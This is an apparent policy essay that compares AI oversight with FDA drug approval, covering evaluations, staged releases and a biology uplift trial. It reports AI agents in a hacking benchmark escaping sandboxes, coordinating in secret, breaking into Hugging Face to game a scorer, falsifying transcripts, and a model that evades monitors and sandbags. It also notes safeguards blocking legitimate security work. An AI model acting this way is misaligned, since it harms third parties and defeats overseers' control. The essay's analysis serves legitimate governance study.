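The lack of good indicators of catastrophic risk is harder to remedy, and it may be Carpenter and Ezell's greatest worry. Drug investigators can draw on decades of research, and a branch of cardiology studies how cancer treatment affects the heart. With AI, experts may be able to describe a harm but have no basis for estimating its probability. They may also fail to think of some harms at all, especially if they assume that nothing can be worse than what has already happened.

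But Carpenter and Ezell also warn that a regulator that refused every model that could conceivably cause a catastrophe would never approve any. It has to consider how likely the catastrophe is and what people would do to prevent or limit it.

The usual reply is that evaluations will improve, and they have. Testers can now give a model long tasks in realistic software and record how often it succeeds. But success in a test is only one part of the risk. For attacks on computer networks, a simple estimate would be:

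expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × average damage from a success

An evaluation gives some information about the second term, under the conditions of the test. It doesn't measure how many people will try to cause harm, how well their targets will defend themselves or how much damage will result. A drug trial measures harm directly, in people similar to those who will take the drug. Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face have shown that some of the harms from AI are real, which was harder to prove in 2024, but the incidents are still too few and too varied to give a reliable rate.

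Carpenter and Ezell suggest adding other kinds of evidence, including incident reports, trials in realistic settings, and interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's answers from its internal calculations. A regulator could also decide on narrower grounds, for instance by refusing a model that gave useful help with a biological weapon, without estimating how many people would ask for it. The regulator would no longer weigh benefit against harm as the FDA does, at least for the gravest dangers, but it would be deciding a question that tests can come closer to answering.

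### What the regulator can see

Unlike a drug company, an AI developer can test its product without anyone outside knowing. This threatens one of the main benefits of approval, that firms test more than they otherwise would. Carpenter and Ezell support this benefit by citing a 2007 economic model by Carpenter and Michael Ting, which assumes that all experiments are public.

If tests are private and cheap, a developer can repeat them until its model passes. Suppose a dangerous model has a 90 per cent chance of failing a test, and the developer tries ten set-ups with independent results. The model's chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The developer would have done more testing, as Carpenter and Ezell predict, but the regulator would know less than if it had seen a single honest attempt. An AI approval process would therefore need a rule that developers register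 and report every test they might rely on, and inspectors to enforce it.

Banking shows how much supervision this can take. The United States had more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and regulators receive hundreds or even thousands of figures from each bank every quarter. No comparable system exists for AI, but the situation has improved since they wrote. CAISI and its British counterpart have tested models before release. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also protects employees who report dangers, but it does not give the state a veto.

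Large-scale development is easier to detect because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity and money. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the companies that supply computing could notice a run that a developer had not reported. This is a good answer to the fear of secret training runs, but it helps much less with fine-tuning, which uses little computing, or with a developer that quietly starts using a new model inside the company. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorized deployment, including internal deployment, among its five main difficulties.

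Foreign developers are harder to control. The FDA can stop a shipment of unapproved pills at the border, but anyone with an internet connection can download model weights published by a foreign company, such as those of DeepSeek's R1. Strict national rules might also drive developers abroad. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement would matter more for AI than it does for medicine. They add that the feared race to the lowest standard did not happen with drugs. European countries long had looser rules than the United States and later moved towards the American ones.

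Carpenter and Ezell hope that regulators will learn what they need to know from lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, before they gain a veto, as happened with drugs. But they concede that the worst AI disasters might be hard to recover from. This is a reason to give regulators a veto early, even though they would at first have few tests good enough to justify using it.

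## AI tests that caused harm before any release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a regulator's power to block releases would not have applied to that model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

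The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure hacking skill. In each task, an agent has to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. To see what its models could do at full strength, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to have no contact with the internet or with other agents. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for fetching software, and that service was connected to the internet.

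OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the trouble back to training runs in the spring:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note for other agents on the shared service | |
| About 26 May | Some reached the internet through the service | A team at OpenAI saw the notes and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | They took administrator control of the service | On-call staff traced a security alert to the ExploitGym test and advised that it need not stop |
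| 4–7 July | They overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | They got back onto the internet and started a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack |
| 19–20 July | They took control of some of OpenAI's own research computers | OpenAI investigated an alert, found its agents and told Hugging Face |
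| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack only because the agents had gone on to attack OpenAI too.

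### What the two investigations found

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. A few refused and wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical.

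Both investigations put much of the blame on impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those probably have no solution. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Training had also encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI found cases in which an agent had earned a reward for tampering with its surroundings to get an answer.

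The investigators disagree somewhat about the motive. OpenAI's technical report describes an attempt to steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags but expected the scorer to reject any they had not obtained in the intended way. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how flags were obtained, so the agents had attacked another company to get around a rule that was not enforced. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have prevented the attack.

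*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* was less independent than an FDA inspection. OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, agreed the questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report, although they say unmarked redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records and could not rule out that it had misled them. The agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so only OpenAI has explained why nobody stopped the tests sooner. A reader commenting on an online copy of the report suggested that the law should require companies to open their records after a severe incident.

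Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. A reviewer would need a record that the model under test cannot alter, just as FDA inspectors need patients' original files.

### What a reviewer could have asked beforehand

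Since thalidomide, American drug law has accounted for the injuries that tests can cause before a drug is sold. OpenAI's rules focused more on release. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment when a model reaches "High" capability, but requires them during development only at the next level, "Critical". On 7 August, after the break-in, OpenAI first warned that a model might have reached the Critical level in hacking. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to comply with American and European law, covers models OpenAI has deployed externally and some internal cases.

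If OpenAI had needed permission for the test, a reviewer would probably have started with containment. The reviewer could not have pointed out the software flaws that the agents exploited, because nobody yet knew about them. But the plan, like the TGN1412 protocol, had a visible weakness, and the reviewer could have asked why supposedly isolated agents shared a service and even login credentials. The reviewer could also have asked how OpenAI would spot an escape. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on the July tests.

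The next concern would have been people outside OpenAI. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part and did not know about the test. OpenAI had some reason to consider the risk to Hugging Face, which hosted material related to OpenAI's evaluations. In May, agents in a separate training run had also used Hugging Face credentials that they found exposed online. If OpenAI had listed the companies most at risk and told them whom to call, Hugging Face might have identified the attacker within hours.

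OpenAI also lacked a firm rule for stopping a test. The staff who handled the June alert worked out that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but let the test continue. OpenAI acted more forcefully in July, but resumed testing two days after opening a security incident, before the leaders responsible for the response knew about the message board. A protocol could have required the test to end after any contact between isolated agents, or between an agent and the internet. It could also have required someone outside the team to approve a restart, as the FDA must after a clinical hold.

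Reporting deadlines like those for drug trials might also have helped. A 15-day limit starting on 26 May would have expired on 10 June, a month before the break-in, and a 7-day limit starting with the June alert would have expired on 4 July, a week before the break-in. But the deadlines would have to cover escapes that had not yet hurt anyone. A deadline that started only when someone suffered harm would have changed little, because OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it connected its agents with the attack.

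At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models, like OpenAI's, had broken into real systems during tests. A headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* gives the number of affected companies as three. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

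### Pauses and safety cases

OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym on 20 July and had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

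OpenAI also adopted a stopping rule. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the responsible staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, staff should have stopped the June test, because they knew the alarm was real. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run it.

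Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July records through its new monitoring system and found that it would have raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the break-in. This result probably overstates how well the system works, since OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitoring. A new escape on 20 September was a better test. A model in training got through a badly configured network control and reached the internet, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. In July the agents had been online for 11 days before OpenAI noticed. Detection was much faster this time, but containment had failed again. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

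On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that included safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for a training run would have to argue that the model cannot do serious harm during training. For ExploitGym, it might have rested on three claims: that the agents could not reach the internet, that they could not reach each other, and that staff would notice if they did. By the end of May the first two were false. A written case would have made it easier to see that the argument for continuing no longer held.

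OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star", not a firm requirement, because it doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, according to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI goes further in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, where it says that it has introduced safety cases and trains frontier models without live internet access. It also requires a safety review, which it carries out itself, before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. But the Hugging Face test took place in the research stage, before the first of those reviews, so a similar test would still depend on the checks within that stage.

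On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before building systems above an agreed level of capability, starting with proof that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for shared rules. The proposal would move the safety check to before development, but InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say who would enforce the limits. One of the proposed measures of capability also relies on figures that outsiders cannot verify.

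### The cost of reviewing tests first

Reviewing tests in advance would slow some of the research that finds these problems. On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI described a different failure in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had let some employees use a model designed for long tasks, and the model misbehaved in ways the existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring that could pause a session, and then restored limited access. OpenAI says that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. If a regulator had kept the model out of use until it passed every known test, OpenAI might have found these failures later.

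The pauses had a similar drawback. In August, many of OpenAI's research projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Safety work was delayed too, although OpenAI gave it priority. Anthropic's halt reduced outside testing just when people had most reason to want it. A crude rule, such as a requirement to keep every filter on during tests, could do more damage. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's hacking filters hindered their investigation, and that access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them was "crucial" to their work.

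These are good arguments against requiring permission before each test, but the drug rules don't require that. A sponsor can add trials to an existing IND without another 30-day wait. An AI regulator could similarly approve a test environment and its stopping rules once, then let the developer run thousands of tests there. The developer would need fresh approval only to give models more access, remove a safeguard or test a much more capable model. That would still cause some delay, but the July and September incidents also caused delay, stopping some of OpenAI's most important training for more than three weeks in total.

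## Releases in stages run by the developers

AI developers already release some models in steps, starting with a few users or a weaker version and widening access if nothing goes badly wrong. The developer chooses the steps, runs most of the tests and decides when to move on, so it fills roles that drug approval divides between the sponsor and the FDA.

### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI made an early attempt at a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. According to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse on social media. So OpenAI published the smallest of four versions in February, with 124 million weights, and larger ones in May (355 million), August (774 million) and November (1.5 billion).

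Meanwhile, outside researchers studied the model for OpenAI. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the next largest 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest version. Investigators in a phase 1 trial similarly compare each dose with the one before. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

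In August OpenAI estimated that software for detecting synthetic text would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. By November its own detector caught about 95 per cent of the text from the largest version of the model. Suppose the detector also correctly identifies 95 per cent of human writing, and that 100 articles in 10,000 are synthetic. It would correctly flag 95 synthetic articles and wrongly flag 495 human ones. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would flag about 100 synthetic articles and 10 human ones. OpenAI released the model even though it agreed that 95 per cent was too low to rely on.

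By then, withholding the largest version of GPT-2 would have kept little from the public. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and other developers had released larger ones. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. But it had never said what result would stop the release, only that a partner's finding or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plans. It also could not have withdrawn the earlier versions, because their weights were already public.

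Hosting a model does not always keep that option open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI began by hosting its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

### Claude Mythos Preview: selected users only

Anthropic had much firmer evidence about Claude Mythos Preview than OpenAI had about GPT-2, which OpenAI held back mostly because of what it might do. In the Mythos Preview system card, the report a developer publishes on its tests, Anthropic says that early signs in training worried it enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely. The review was meant to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026.

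Anthropic then found that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) with almost no human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the example of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times.

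On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay by the amount of text processed. Drug sponsors face much tighter limits on charging for an unapproved product.

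Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models before release since early 2024, with the developers' voluntary cooperation. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first scouting to full control, that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. But the network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had got inside.

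Three successes in ten attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for the true success rate. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large could still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version also finished a second simulation that the earlier one had not. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, which would mean the April results were out of date within weeks.

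OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the model also outscored Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level tasks, by 71.4 to 68.6 per cent. Epoch AI notes that some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger, because OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 and no catastrophe followed. But safeguards may have helped prevent one. The two companies had similar test results and made different release decisions, which is to be expected when each sets its own standard.

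Anthropic widened access over the next few months. On 22 May it reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The post also said that general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

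A week later Anthropic released two models. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Mythos 5 went to selected partners and Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, went to paying customers. The US government later ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both. Fable 5 blocked a range of security work that can serve either attack or defence, which is one way to compensate for imprecise filters. The safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June, but a drug sponsor would have had to show the FDA what had changed. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models.

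### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The system card states that the decision to hold back Mythos Preview did not follow from Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Such a framework lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each and says what the company must do if a model crosses it. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Another is the ability to speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one.

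Anthropic's summary of how Mythos Preview measured up to the policy covered known weapons, new weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic still restricted the model because of its hacking ability, on its own judgement. That flexibility worked well here, but it also means the policy would have allowed Anthropic not to restrict the model.

Until February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether each model needed the protections of a particular "AI Safety Level", and it designed evaluations to determine this. Version 3.0 of the policy removed this step. Anthropic must still say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it now puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk, which it publishes in regular Risk Reports. Its experience with Mythos Preview gives some support for the change, because the model got top marks on many of the objectively scored tests,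 which left Anthropic relying more on trends and staff impressions.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, in the revision, Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The old pledge was the closest thing in the policy to a clinical hold, although Anthropic could always rewrite it. The new version took effect on 24 February, the same day Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use, though the timing may be a coincidence.

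Anthropic may also have missed a deadline in the new policy. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, it has to publish a discussion of how the model changes the risks. It published this discussion on 7 April. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this was too late because launch partners already had the model, and Anthropic's announcement says many of them had been using it for several weeks. Whether Anthropic was late depends on whether giving a model to partners counts as releasing it. The FDA avoids this problem by counting from the first person who takes the drug.

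OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels for hacking ability. A model reaches High if it can, for example, develop working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws. It reaches Critical if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit such flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

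### GPT-6 Astra: from a warning to a release in 27 days

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and started monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. It also required new versions to pass behavioural tests before employees could use them, and began with a period of restricted use. This is one of the closest counterparts to phase 1 among these releases, because a small group used the model first and a bad result could stop others from getting it.

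Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the answers might have leaked into its training data. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and, during the test, found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also saw Astra break out of a well-protected browser and take over the computer running the browser.

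On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra was the first model to reach Critical, the highest level of danger in the company's framework. OpenAI began releasing it two days later. The framework requires stronger safeguards at that level but still allows release, and OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient. As evidence, it reported that Astra had refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not say what percentage would have been too low. About one request in 12 still got past the model itself, and OpenAI relied on separate filters to catch those.

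According to OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), OpenAI released Astra first to selected organizations and kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. It planned to give more defenders access to these abilities later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model did much better than its predecessor on easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none in the top category.

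The evidence about Astra's behaviour was harder to interpret. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's internal work, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to try. It can also deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. The lower count is encouraging, but it depends on monitors that OpenAI knows are less reliable with this model.

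AISI published its findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. It reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. OpenAI had already described AISI's findings in the system card on launch day, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

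OpenAI's own test had given the opposite result. It gave both models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, and left tempting security systems within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into them in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. The results may differ because OpenAI had worked hard on the kind of failure it had just suffered, and the improvement did not carry over to a different kind of attack. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how this test related to Astra's training and to caution that a lack of observed failures does not prove reliability. On 22 September, it corrected some health scores that came from a faulty set-up. The FDA would normally expect a sponsor to make such corrections before the agency's decision.

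### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that did not happen

On the day AISI published its findings, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

OpenAI gave up a planned product, GPT-6.1, because of a safety test, so a developer's own checks can stop a release. But OpenAI released Astra even though it had also gone beyond its scope in AISI's simulations. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have raised its standard after the September escape. When the FDA rejects a drug, rival companies can sometimes learn from the rejection letter, but OpenAI's rivals have less information about its decision.

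### Phases without endpoints

These releases had some of the features of a drug trial:

| Model | Who had access first | What the developer examined | What would have stopped the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Anyone, but only to the smallest version | Credibility, detection, signs of misuse | A worrying finding of no stated size |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff, then about 50 organizations | A 24-hour review, then hacking ability | A failed review; after that, Anthropic's judgement |
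| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's staff, then selected organizations | Hacking ability, resistance to misuse, respect for limits | Failed tests before internal use; before release, OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards were too weak |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's own testers | Whether it stayed within its authorized scope | Unreliable behaviour, which did stop it |

In each case the developer made the decision. An Anthropic employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision on how a model changes the company's risk assessment.

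The last column contains no numbers. Pfizer and BioNTech said in advance how many infections they would count and how sure they would have to be that the vaccine worked. A developer could likewise state, before testing a model, what rate of unauthorized attacks would delay its release. AISI's result for Astra would then have either met the standard or failed it. Without one, OpenAI could weigh the result against better ones and go ahead with the release.

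The early stages also produced less information than they could have. Anthropic counted the flaws its partners found, which is good evidence of a benefit. A trial report would also include how many people used the model, how often they misused it, how often it did something they had not asked for, and how many flaws the same teams would have found without it. The developer would need these figures to judge whether 200 organizations had used the model safely or had not reported problems.

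The third gap is that no outsider has the power to block a release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access to the next model after an unflattering report. The board could not veto a release, but it would fix this weakness of voluntary testing with little added burden. But outside testers can also cause accidents. In one of AISI's own hacking tests, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

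### The developers' case

Anthropic's best argument for running its own stages is speed. In June it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. If a regulator had spent ten months reviewing the model, as the FDA aims to do for most new drugs, defenders might have lost most of their head start. Patients usually get little benefit from a drug while the FDA reviews it, but Anthropic's partners were using the model to fix software while the public waited. The fixes were slow, though, and Anthropic said that finding flaws had become easier than checking and repairing them.

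Developers can also use each stage to improve the next. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before applying them to one like Mythos Preview. OpenAI based the system that monitors Astra's customers on the one it had built for its own staff. A regulator would make this learning harder if it demanded finished safeguards at the start, but it could allow for such learning by approving one stage at a time.

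A cautious company acting alone can delay the spread of a dangerous ability only until a less cautious rival catches up, which took less than nine months with GPT-2. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic similarly called it "alarming" that developers seemed on course to build superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry.

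## A randomized trial of what AI adds to novices' laboratory skill

Researchers call the difference that an AI model makes to people's performance "uplift". Unlike Anthropic's count of the flaws its partners found, a randomized trial run by the research nonprofit Active Site in the summer of 2025 measured uplift. It tested whether AI models could help beginners with the laboratory work involved in making a virus.

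Written tests had suggested that AI models might help novices with laboratory work. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about fixing failed experiments in their own specialties. But a beginner with good instructions can still ruin an experiment.

### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 adults recruited around Boston through universities, social media and community events. None had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and 81 per cent were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.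 Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI beforehand, then worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

Using only low-risk materials, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The primary endpoint was success at all three.

The participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who judged their samples did not. An ethics board approved the protocol. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, was one of three funders and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

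Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began and registered a detailed analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. Between the two registrations, they replaced their planned statistical test, which was unsuitable for so few successes. They also lowered the standard for producing virus after the sessions had ended, because the original was too high for the materials they had supplied. They didn't know which group the lower standard would help, so this change is less suspicious than a late change to an endpoint would normally be.

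### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed this result.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it, but even this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the work.

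Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86 per cent probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it uses much more of the data. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation for the overall results.

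### How many people the trial needed

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. The tasks were much harder for beginners than the pilot work had suggested.

Suppose AI doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, using the usual two-sided 5 per cent threshold:

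n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.066 × 0.934) + (0.132 × 0.868)] ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 317

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two groups, and the last term is the square of the difference between them. A trial would therefore need about 320 people per group, more than four times as many as Active Site had. Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement, which reduces the number to about 250. They calculate that their own trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

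The result does count against a very large effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the result in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast for the AI group was a 27 per cent success rate, or about 21 successes instead of the actual four. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

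Sample size matters more for AI than for most drug trials. A drug company that tests too few patients will probably fail to prove a benefit, so it has a reason to run a large trial. An AI developer that wants to show its model gives no dangerous help has a reason to run a small one, because a small trial is likely to show no statistically significant effect.

The FDA dealt with a similar problem in 2008, when it asked makers of new diabetes drugs to show that the upper end of the confidence interval for heart risk was below 1.8 times the risk in the comparison group. A sponsor with too little data could not meet that standard. If an AI regulator required trials to rule out a doubling of the success rate, Active Site's trial would not have met the requirement. Even if AI made no difference, a trial would need roughly 460 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a doubling.

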